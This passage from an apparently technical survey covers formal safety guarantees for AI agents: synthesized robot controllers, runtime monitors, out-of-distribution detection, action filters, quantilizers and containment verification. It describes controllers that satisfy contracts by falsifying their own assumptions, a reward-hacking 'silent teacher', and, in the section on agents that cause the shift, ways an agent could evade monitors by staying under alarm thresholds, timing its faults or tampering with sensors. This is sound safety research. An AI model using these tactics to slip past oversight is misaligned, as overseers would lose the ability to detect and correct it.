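Other methods have different requirements. The controllers that Ehlers and colleagues compute must always leave it possible for both the assumptions and the guarantees to hold, so the robot may corner the obstacle only temporarily. Computing them is no harder than ordinary GR(1) synthesis. An earlier method for full temporal logic first looks for a controller that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees, and accepts a weaker one if none exists, but it takes doubly exponential time. Assume-admissible synthesis supposes that the environment has goals of its own and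 never uses a strategy when another would do at least as well against every opponent and better against some. That is a stronger assumption than Majumdar and colleagues make, and it may not describe real people well. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, compute controllers that don't prevent the environment from meeting any of its assumptions.

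### Traps in robot controllers

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, used synthesis to produce supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action and respond when that action succeeds or fails. They tried four kinds of task: running a coffee maker, solving a river-crossing puzzle, fetching groceries with a simulated robot, and flying a quadcopter. In their model, the environment determines whether each action succeeds. If it could report failure every time, most tasks would be impossible, so the contract has to cover repeated failure.

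A natural assumption is that a robot that keeps trying will eventually succeed. For moving, they first wrote this as

GF(the robot tries to move ⇒ the move succeeds).

This assumption was too weak, because it is also true at any step when the robot isn't trying to move. The grocery robot had to log each failure before it tried again, and every logging step satisfied the assumption. The environment could therefore make every move fail without violating the assumption, so the contract was unrealizable.

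Conner and colleagues then added a flag that goes up when the robot tries to move and comes down only after a move succeeds. The assumption became

GF(the flag is up ⇒ a move succeeds).

The contract was now realizable, but the system could make the assumption false. After a failed move, the controller could permanently stop trying to move. The flag would then stay up and no move would succeed, so the assumption would be false and the controller would no longer have to deliver the groceries.

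One of the resulting controllers had a cycle of three states in which the robot kept trying to put an item down and never tried to move. No path led from that cycle to the finished task. The researchers computed 44 controllers for the grocery task with this assumption, using two encodings and 22 variable orderings, and an automatic audit found traps like this in all of them. Such traps also appeared in the quadcopter's controllers and when the researchers added doors to the grocery task.

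The audit explores every state that a finished controller can reach and checks for dead ends, errors in how the controller starts actions and receives their results, and cycles from which the goal is unreachable. In these cases it stopped the software from turning the strategies into programs that a robot could run. A controller can still pass the audit without ever reaching its goal, because the audit accepts a cycle with an exit even if the controller might go around it forever.

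Every contract that led to a trap had failed the well-separation test, but several others failed it and still produced usable controllers. One reason is that the test ignores the system's own rules. The grocery contract assumed that the robot never carries two items at once, and a separate rule stopped the robot from picking up a second one. Because the test ignored that rule, it flagged a violation that no real controller could cause. When the researchers rewrote the assumption to limit the environment's next move instead of describing the current state, the false alarm disappeared in all seven versions they tried, and the controllers stayed the same. The test is therefore useful as a warning, and the audit can show whether a particular controller has a trap.

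Conner and colleagues also added a guarantee that the robot would keep retrying unfinished actions. This made no difference to the controllers, including the one with the three-state trap. The new guarantee applied only if the assumptions held, and the controller could still make one of them false.

Dropping the assumption about success and weakening the guarantee solved the problem. The new guarantee is that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or one of its actions fails. This version produced controllers that passed the audit for every task, with both encodings. A controller can no longer meet the contract by making the assumption about success false, but if failures never stop, the robot may never finish.

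### From controllers to AI agents

None of these controllers has aims. The synthesis program searched for any strategy that satisfied a formula, and parking satisfied it. The examples are therefore weak evidence that capable agents will tend to sabotage the assumptions behind their guarantees. They are much stronger evidence that a scoring rule can produce this behavior. If developers train or select AI agents by whether they meet a contract, and count the contract as met whenever its assumption is false, the search may find the same loophole even if the agent isn't hostile.

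Suppose a company's AI agent must resolve every complaint for which the customer supplies complete details. The agent could meet this contract by asking for so many details that no customer ever supplies them all. Klein and Pnueli's test suggests asking of any such contract whether the agent could still meet it if the job itself were impossible. Here it could, so the company should limit what the agent may ask for or stop treating incomplete complaints as successes. Adding more promises about complaints with complete details would not help, just as the extra guarantee didn't help the grocery robot.

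Bloem and colleagues discuss a better scoring rule, which gives 2 points for meeting the guarantee, 1 for missing it when the assumption is false, and 0 for missing it when the assumption is true. This gives an agent that can meet the guarantee a reason to do so, but an agent that expects to miss it still gains a point by breaking the assumption.

Developers can avoid this by rewarding only the task. A robot that earned points for reaching its corners would gain nothing by parking in someone else's. It would break an assumption only when that helped with the task or happened as a side effect, though this could still happen often, according to the selection argument. The proof would then be just as useless to the people relying on it, even though the agent got no reward for meeting the contract by breaking its assumption.

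The remedies also require a finite game that a computer can solve. The maze has only 30 arrangements of two robots in six cells. One handwritten contract for the grocery robot with doors had 62 yes-or-no variables, which allow about five billion billion combinations. Synthesis took about an hour, but the well-separation test had not finished after 12 hours. A model of an AI agent that writes to people and runs programs would be far larger, and nobody has a complete list of the agent's possible moves.

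Finally, a program can find only the interference that its model represents. If the maze's model let two robots share a cell, parking would look harmless and the contract would pass the well-separation test, although real robots would still block each other. As a physical example, Maoz and Ringert (2019) report in *Spectra* that one controller for the Lego forklift tried to lift cargo when it had already lifted some, and destroyed the lifting mechanism. Their published contract assumes that the lift motor eventually confirms every lift, which may well be false once the lift is broken. They added a rule against lifting twice only after the damage showed that they needed it.

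## Detecting that the world has left the model's domain of validity

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while a system operates, whether observations still fit the model or its assumptions. It can sometimes reveal a false assumption before anything breaks.

In the house with the 3-kilowatt heater, a monitor could test the stated assumption that the house loses at most 0.1 kilowatts per degree by comparing the heater's power use with the indoor and outdoor temperatures. It could also compare the indoor temperature with the model's prediction, or check whether each reading resembles past readings.

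Suppose somebody opens the windows when it is 10 degrees outside, doubling the heat loss. The heater now needs 2 kilowatts instead of 1 to hold the house at 20 degrees. It can supply that easily, so the temperature matches the prediction. The heater also uses 2 kilowatts on ordinary winter days, so no single reading looks unusual. Only the check on heat loss raises an alarm, hours before the outside temperature falls to 0 and the house cools to 15. On a record cold day, by contrast, the readings would look unusual even if the model were still accurate.

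### Completing the proof while the machine runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from a safety proof. Its main example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the water level *x* at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow *f* into the tank, with a negative flow draining it. In the model, the water never rises above the maximum level *m* if the controller keeps *f* at or below (*m* − *x*)/ε. If the tank holds 100 liters, it contains 95, and the controller runs every 10 seconds, the limit is 0.5 liters per second.

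The obvious monitor would check that the level is below 100, but by the time that check fails, the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead takes two consecutive measurements and checks whether the model could have produced the change between them. If *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ are the new level, the flow and the time since the controller last ran, the main conditions are

−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε,  *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺,  0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε.

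To find the conditions the monitor checks, the software tries to prove, before the machine starts, that the model allows every possible change. That proof cannot succeed, and the steps it leaves unproved become those conditions. Because the difficult reasoning is already done, the monitor only has to put measured numbers into a formula.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of measurements passes, the tank is safe at each measurement. Each passing pair is a step the model allows, so the model allows the whole run, and the original proof covers every run the model allows. The monitor checks that the model contains the real system's behavior only along the path the system takes, which is much easier than ensuring this everywhere, as a sound overapproximation must.

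However, this check detects a deviation only after it happens. ModelPlex therefore adds two checks on the controller's commands before they reach the valves. One replaces unsafe commands, such as 0.8 liters per second when the limit is 0.5, with safe ones. The other leaves a margin for errors in the model. If the designers assume that leaks and similar effects add at most 0.1 liters per second, the controller may add only 0.4 at a level of 95, because 95 + 10 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 100.

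If someone adds 0.3 liters per second to the tank with a hose, the level can reach 102 before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Instead of assuming that the model is right, their method assumes that it won't be wrong by more than a stated amount before the next check. This assumption is much weaker, but someone still has to justify it.

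*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the program that runs on a robot. The proofs do not establish that the physical model is faithful, so verified monitors check this during operation. An alarm is most useful while the system can still undo the action that caused it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a fallback can fully recover from a violation if the action has had no permanent physical effect, as with a bad command that has not yet reached the motors.

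A monitor also needs something it can measure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some properties engineers can verify in advance cannot be monitored directly. A water level is easy to measure, but a self-driving car's monitor has to recognize other vehicles. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that this usually takes machine learning, so the monitor may make the same kinds of mistake as the system it guards. They suggest combining varied methods of perception and backing up complicated monitors with simpler ones.

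### Betting against the model

Many models predict only probabilities. If a model gives a machine a 1% chance of a fault at each step, one or two faults do not contradict it. An ordinary statistical test with a 1% false alarm rate is designed for one look at the data, so a monitor that repeats the test at every step will probably raise a false alarm eventually.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a solution based on gambling. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and stakes all of it at every step on what will happen next. If the model is right, the odds are fair, so the bettor cannot expect to make money. The monitor raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches $100.

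If the model is right, a bettor who starts with $1 and bets at the model's fair odds has at most a 1/100 chance of ever reaching $100, however long the monitor runs. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching $100 would have an expected wealth of more than $1, which fair odds rule out. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) credits this result to the mathematician Jean Ville.

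Suppose the real fault rate is 0.1 instead of the model's 0.01. The best bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by the real probability of what happened divided by the model's probability. That is 0.1/0.01 = 10 after a fault, and 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, after a step without one. These odds are fair under the model, because 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1. Under the real rate, the logarithm of the wealth grows at each step by an average of

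0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 0.909 ≈ 0.144.

Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the alarm takes about 4.6/0.144, or 32 steps. (The exact average is about 38, because the fault that sets off the alarm usually takes the wealth well past $100.)

Whether 32 steps is fast enough depends on how soon the faults do harm. If a step is one second and the machine takes an hour to overheat, there is plenty of time. If a step is one trip by a delivery robot, the alarm comes after about three faults, each of which can injure someone. One fault alone can never trigger the alarm, because it raises a bettor's starting $1 to only $10.

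The delay is much longer if the model is only slightly wrong. These figures use the same estimate and the best bet for each rate:

| Real fault rate | Steps until the alarm | Faults by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 110 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1,200 | 24 |
| 0.011 | 94,000 | 1,000 |

The designer of a real monitor doesn't know the fault rate in advance. A bettor who expected 0.1 when the rate was 0.02 would almost certainly lose money in the long run and probably never raise an alarm. Bettors can guard against this by splitting the first dollar among several bets, each assuming a different rate. If the bet on the true rate gets a tenth of the money, it has to grow by another factor of 10, which adds about 16 steps when the rate is 0.1.

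A shift that starts late is a bigger problem because it takes longer to detect. While the model is still right, a bettor who expects a rate of 0.1 steadily loses money. After 1,000 normal steps, the bettor would need roughly 500 more steps after the shift just to win back the losses. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) finds that the detection delay grows in proportion to how late the shift starts. In experiments in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), one method's median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples.

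*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reviews a method that avoids this by starting a new $1 bet at every step. With so many bets, false alarms will eventually occur, so the method limits how often they occur on average. Keeping them to about one in a million steps requires an alarm threshold of $1,000,000, which the bet in the example takes about 96 steps to reach.

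*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) applies betting directly to the models that verifiers use, including those that allow a range of probabilities. With a range, a bet is fair only if it has no expected profit under any probability in the range. In the paper's example, a robot moves left or right along a line, and the model gives each move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A wind from the left raises the success rate to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. Both rates are outside the range, so the model is wrong.

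But if the robot goes left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, as a model in the middle of the range would predict. A monitor that counted only successes would never detect the wind, but one that also recorded the direction would. Kurečka and colleagues prove that some existing monitors cannot detect such errors. They tested their own in 925 cases across 23 environments and found that well-chosen information about the past greatly reduced the number of undetected errors.

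They also prove that, for a broad class of models, every monitor has a betting counterpart with the same limit on false alarms that raises the alarm at least as early on every possible run. Choosing the bets is difficult, because a betting monitor quickly detects only the errors its bets would profit from.

### Inputs unlike the past data

A third kind of monitor, the out-of-distribution detector, needs no world model. It learns from normal examples alone to recognize inputs from a different distribution. Such detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks, but theorists have found severe limits.

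*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution data for every possible pair of normal and abnormal sources. One reason is that the sources can overlap. A working thermometer and one stuck at 20 degrees can both read 20, so you can't tell from a single reading of 20 which one produced it. The paper also shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the sources never overlap. It gives conditions under which detection is learnable, and these cover images whose content and style clearly differ from the normal ones.

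*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Detection may be unlearnable even when the normal and abnormal sources don't overlap and the learner can take as many examples as it likes before answering. Any finite set of normal readings has gaps, and an abnormal source might produce values only in those gaps.

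A minimum distance between normal and abnormal inputs solves this. If abnormal readings are always more than half a degree from any possible normal one, a detector can safely accept every reading within half a degree of a past example. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all normal readings. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data often have properties like this one. That is encouraging for natural shifts, but an agent could produce abnormal inputs very close to normal ones.

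Researchers have studied such inputs in image recognition, where an attacker can often make a program misclassify a picture by changing it very slightly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting altered pictures is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a program either correctly classifies or rejects every picture within distance ε of an original. It can be turned into a program that correctly classifies every picture within ε/2. Given an altered picture, the new program searches within ε/2 of it for a picture that the old program accepts, and uses the old program's label for that picture. The picture it finds is within ε of the original, so the label is correct.

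The theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier, because the search would usually take far too long. But the search needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that data, more than computation, limits how robust classifiers are. Tramèr therefore used the theorem to check whether published detection claims were plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Other researchers later defeated many of the detectors completely.

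Another approach is to test only whether a shift matters. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduces a scheme in which a learning program gets labeled examples from the old distribution and unlabeled ones from the new, then either rejects the new data or returns a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it returns must have a low error rate on the new data, and it must not reject data whose distribution hasn't changed. It may accept shifted data if its classifier still works on them. One of the paper's algorithms compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the two sets, and rejects the new data if these differ too much.

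This gives a certificate without assuming anything about the new inputs, but unlabeled inputs can't show that the correct answers have changed. If a bank's new applicants look exactly like the old ones but are much less likely to repay, the program will accept them and its predictions will be wrong. The guarantee allows for this with an extra error term, which is large when no single classifier could do well on both the old and the new data.

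The original algorithms covered simple classifiers, such as those that separate two classes with a flat boundary, and well-behaved training data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the approach to some neural networks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that, without assumptions about the training data, rejecting a whole data set is computationally as hard as deciding which single inputs to reject. There is strong evidence that this is intractable even for flat boundaries. It becomes feasible for flat boundaries if the program can request the correct labels of inputs it chooses. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposed a new standard for the error and showed that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning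 from data that no available classifier fits perfectly. These results are still far from certifying a monitor for an AI agent that writes programs and sends email.

### Certifying one transition at a time

An agent's model may be accurate about some things and not others, so a single guarantee for everything the agent might do can be useless. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a version of this. Suppose developers want to guarantee that an agent achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on every goal. If its policy falls short of the best one anywhere, some long enough goal breaks the guarantee. For example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time at a stage where 100% is possible will fall below half if a goal repeats that stage 69 times. The same happens if the guarantee asks for a tenth or a thousandth of the best rate, so a guarantee that is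 uniform over all goals becomes vacuous. (The proof covers agents whose choice depends only on the current state and the goal.)

Lu and colleagues instead certify single transitions, such as the chance that pressing a button opens a door. They offer the agent a choice between two goals, such as opening the door exactly 29 times in 99 tries or exactly 30 times, and see which one it pursues. An agent that acts as if the chance were 0.3 will prefer the higher number until the numbers get close to 30, and then switch. The switching point reveals the probability that the agent is using. If there are *n* tries and the agent achieves at least 1 − δ of the best possible success rate on these goals, the estimate differs from the true probability *P* by at most

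1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2δ).

With *n* = 99 and δ = 0.01, this is less than 0.008.

Developers could use such certificates to stop an agent whose plan depends on an uncertified transition, while ignoring errors about transitions the plan doesn't use. But the theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The certification algorithm also requires the transition's true probability, so it can confirm that the agent is right about a door engineers already understand, but it can't discover how an unfamiliar door works. The certificate covers only the agent's model. The verifier's model may still be wrong about the same transition, and either model can become wrong if the agent jams the door.

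### When the monitored agent causes the shift

Most of these methods assume that changes in the world do not depend on the monitor. But the monitor may influence an agent's behavior, or that behavior may defeat the monitor by accident.

The agent may cause harm before the alarm goes off. In the betting example, a delay of a few dozen steps is acceptable if faults can accumulate for a while without causing harm. A capable agent could carry out a harmful plan in five steps, and none of those steps need be a fault that the bettor bets on. Faster sampling helps only if the monitor can gather evidence more quickly than the agent can act. Checking commands before they take effect avoids this delay, but the check has to predict what each command will do, so it again depends on the model.

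An agent may also stay under the threshold. According to the table, it could raise the fault rate from 0.01 to 0.011 for about 94,000 steps before an alarm, causing about 94 extra faults. Or it could keep the rate at 0.01 but cause the faults at the worst moments, and a monitor that only counted faults would not detect this.

Behavior that the monitor misses is dangerous only if the verifier's model also excludes it. If everything the agent does is within the range the model allows, the proof still covers it. Engineers can reduce the danger by widening that range, so that the proof covers small deviations, or by monitoring more of what the agent does. For instance, if the proof allows for a fault rate of up to 0.02, a rise to 0.011 is still covered.

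Training can make a monitor worse at detecting when the world has left the model's domain of validity. If developers penalize an agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm, they will probably favor policies that avoid alarms, including some that leave the domain without triggering one. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that the monitor exists.

Finally, the agent may affect the sensors. A household robot that puts a lamp next to the thermometer makes it read higher than the room's actual temperature, whether or not the robot meant to. If the water tank's level reading were faked to match the model, the monitor would accept it while the tank overflowed. ModelPlex's theorem covers the measured states, so the proof applies to the real tank only if the measurements are accurate. More sensors help if the agent cannot reach them all, but that is another shielding condition that somebody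 has to maintain.

### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring redundant

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal but later became a critic of it, thinks that monitoring AI systems for anomalies is an excellent idea. But he argues that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring, so if he is right, they don't seem to trust their own proofs.

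A guarantee is conditional on the model's assumptions, and the monitor tests whether they still hold. In the water tank example, a hose that the model leaves out could make the proof irrelevant without making it invalid, and the monitor is there to detect the hose. The proof is still needed alongside the monitor, because without it a passing check would show only that the tank was behaving as expected, not that it would avoid overflowing.

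Hatfield-Dodds is right that an unconditional guarantee would leave a monitor nothing to do, and his objection is a fair warning about the word "guarantee". Once safety depends on a monitor, the overall claim depends on how often the monitor warns in time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world leaves the model's domain during a year, and the monitor catches 90% of such exits early enough for a safe fallback to take over. The chance of an uncaught exit is then 0.1%, which is a tenfold improvement but not a proof. If engineers measured the 90% on exits caused by cold winters and worn sensors, it may be far too high for exits that the agent causes.

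## Restricting the agent's actions to keep the assumptions true

Developers can use a monitor to detect when the world has left the model's domain of validity, and they can also try to stop the agent from causing this. Dalrymple and colleagues would make staying within that domain part of the specification when the model is based on physics, and the same clause makes sense for simpler models. If *V* is the set of states in which a model is accurate enough, the specification becomes "nothing bad happens, and the state stays in *V*".

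Proving this about the agent's whole policy before release is very hard when the policy is a large neural network, so most methods restrict what the agent can do and prove something about the restriction instead.

### Action filters

An action filter sits between an agent and the world and blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a filter a shield.

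Suppose a delivery robot's model is accurate only on dry floors, and the robot is 10 meters from a wet patch. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 8 meters to stop from 4 m/s and 12.5 meters from 5 m/s. A filter that checked only whether the robot's next position was dry would let it speed up to 5 m/s, and then it could not stop before reaching the wet patch.

The filter therefore needs the set *W* of states from which the robot can stay in *V* forever. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that the model allows after action *a* in state *s*, then *W* is the largest part of *V* in which every state has at least one action with *M*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*. The filter permits only those actions. A robot that starts in *W* always has a permitted action and never leaves *V*, whatever actions its planner proposes.

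This argument assumes that the model is a sound overapproximation within *V*, that the filter's record of the current state is correct, and that the robot can't bypass the filter. If somebody spills water and the filter's map still shows a dry floor, the filter will let the robot drive into the puddle because every check will pass.

### Keeping a way back

Computing *W* means considering every state in advance, which is impractical for complicated machines. Engineers often use a simplex architecture instead, which combines a high-performance controller that hasn't been fully verified with a simpler fallback controller that takes over when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed maneuver that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

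In the traditional design, engineers verify the fallback controller before the machine starts. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking the fallback's plans during operation. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a sequence that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe.
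3. A decision module uses the model to check that the whole sequence is safe, even if the machine repeats the last command forever.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The robot could speed up to 4 m/s if the rest of the sequence brought it to a stop in time, but not to 5 m/s. Because the module always has a safe sequence stored, the machine stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. Mehmood and colleagues tested this architecture with neural networks that steered simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks caused a collision on their own, but with the architecture, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like a roundabout.

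The theorem requires an accurate model, and the module checks the stored sequence with the same model as everything else, so the architecture protects only against bad controllers. If a monitor raises an alarm because the model has failed, the stored sequence may be unsafe too. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the fallback a more limited specification and a model that assumes less about the surroundings, so the fallback is more likely to work when the main model is wrong.

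The agent must also have a safe state to stop in. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but an AI agent that sends email may have no equivalent, because switching it off doesn't recall the messages it has already sent.

### Avoiding poorly known states

Filters need somebody to draw the boundary, whereas pessimistic planning tries to find it from data. MOReL, a method that Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, trains several models on the same recorded data and treats a situation as unknown if the models disagree about it. In the simulated world used for planning, entering an unknown situation ends the run with a large penalty. This discourages plans that look good only because one model is wrong. If all the models make the same mistake, they will agree, and the planner may still choose a plan that exploits it.

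*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. The method subtracts a penalty from each estimate, which should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. If the penalty is always at least as large as the overestimate, no answer can be chosen because its reward was overestimated.

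An agent in an unfamiliar situation could also ask a mentor what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of asking and the amount by which the agent falls short of the mentor's performance can approach zero over long periods.

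The method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lets the agent act alone only in states close to ones it has already asked about. The measure of closeness must therefore reflect danger. If a robot has asked about a dry floor, and a wet floor looks almost the same to its camera, it won't ask about the wet one.

### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit how hard the agent searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted base distribution γ over actions, such as the plans that people would make and how often they would make them. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, in proportion to γ. It therefore chooses any action *a* with probability at most

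γ(*a*)/*q*.

Suppose one human plan in a million leads to disaster. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%, where they make up one plan in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 therefore causes a disaster with probability at most one in 10,000. More generally, if an action can carry hidden costs but no hidden benefits, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The bound holds for any error in the utility estimates, and designers don't have to know which plans are dangerous. This is very useful when they can't list an agent's methods in advance.

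A smaller *q* gives better plans but a weaker bound. The table uses the earlier example, where the plans' true values and the errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 1. The averages exclude the effect of disasters.

| *q* | Average true value of the chosen plan | Highest possible disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
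| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 1 in 100 |

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the bound can fail if plans have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. For example, suppose half of all human plans do 10 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 10 units of unmeasured harm. The average hidden cost is zero, but if the harmful half score higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will always choose a harmful plan.

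Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. They beat ordinary optimizers on all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on a task with a hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, although one of these, a pinball game, was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent has to take three unusual steps to break a shielding condition, and people take each one independently with probability 1%. The full sequence then has a base rate of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with *q* = 0.01 might take all three every time, because the upper limit on each step's probability is 0.01/0.01 = 1. If it chose whole plans instead, the limit for the full sequence would be one in 10,000.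 *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long series of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent, which would not hold for steps that are harmful only in combination.

### When the trusted behavior is a prediction

Nobody knows the exact distribution of human plans, so in practice γ would come from a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model may provide little protection in new situations.

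They consider a common way of training language models. Developers first train an imitator to predict human text, then reward the model for good answers while penalizing it for departing from the imitator. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent π and an imitator β, this is the average of

ln(π(behavior)/β(behavior))

over the agent's behavior. Always doing something to which the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 costs ln 22,000, or about 10.

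The imitator may give a small probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. Suppose it has watched someone work in a building that has never had a power cut. It could hypothesize that the person will carry on as before if the power fails, or that the person will then do whatever earns the most reward. Both hypotheses predict the past behavior equally well, so the imitator can prefer the first only because it is simpler. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, an ideal imitator still gives the second hypothesis a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million.

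An agent that behaves normally until a power cut and then maximizes its reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 20 × ln 2, or 14, however long it continues after the power cut. More training data doesn't solve the problem unless the data include a power cut, and even then there will probably be some other simple event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen for the first time grows extremely slowly.

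Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The KL limit was 20 for the whole conversation. The agent used much of this limit early on by switching to silence, and staying silent then used very little more. The student was silent too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Lowering the limit to 10 reduced the silence but did not eliminate it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the teachers in the training data would behave like this. Another AI model preferred the original imitator's conversations to the agent's 89% of the time with the limit at 20 and 85% with it at 10.

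A silent teacher is a mild failure. The theory also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could build, and the experiment didn't test whether the policies with the highest reward are simple enough to have a low KL divergence from the imitator. But the experiment shows that a limit on KL divergence can permit behavior that the demonstrators would almost never engage in.

A quantilizer that uses a learned imitator has the same weakness. If people would cause a disaster one time in a million but the imitator would cause one a thousandth of the time in a new situation, the bound on the quantilizer's chance of disaster for *q* = 0.01 is one in ten.

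Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any still-plausible hypothesis about the person. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The imitator uses 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Limiting an agent's KL divergence from the imitator then limits its divergence from the person at least as tightly.

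Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced it, also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the person or the imitator chose it. Drivers who are more aggressive around self-driving cars would break this assumption even if the cars drove exactly like people.

Later work puts the caution into the reward instead. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), agents trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Agents trained on a pessimistic reward did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the original model. This suggests staying close to an imitator is not always necessary, but good performance in such tests is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

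### A guarantee at the action boundary

AI agents usually act through a framework, a program that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the framework instead of the model. The framework provides an action boundary, a checked interface that all of the agent's effects on the world are supposed to pass through.

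Moon and Varshney proved that a safety policy holds at every step, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses from the permitted types. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state before an action, the action, the event the framework produces and the state afterward. They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework, with four types of action. They proved that the agent can read files only in its own workspace, can use only the tools on an approved list and can't exceed a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the proof checker Dafny verified them.

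This adversarial guarantee holds regardless of what the AI wants or how capable it is, provided that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the boundary. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. They also recommend other forms of isolation, because the theorem doesn't cover operating system bugs or hardware faults.

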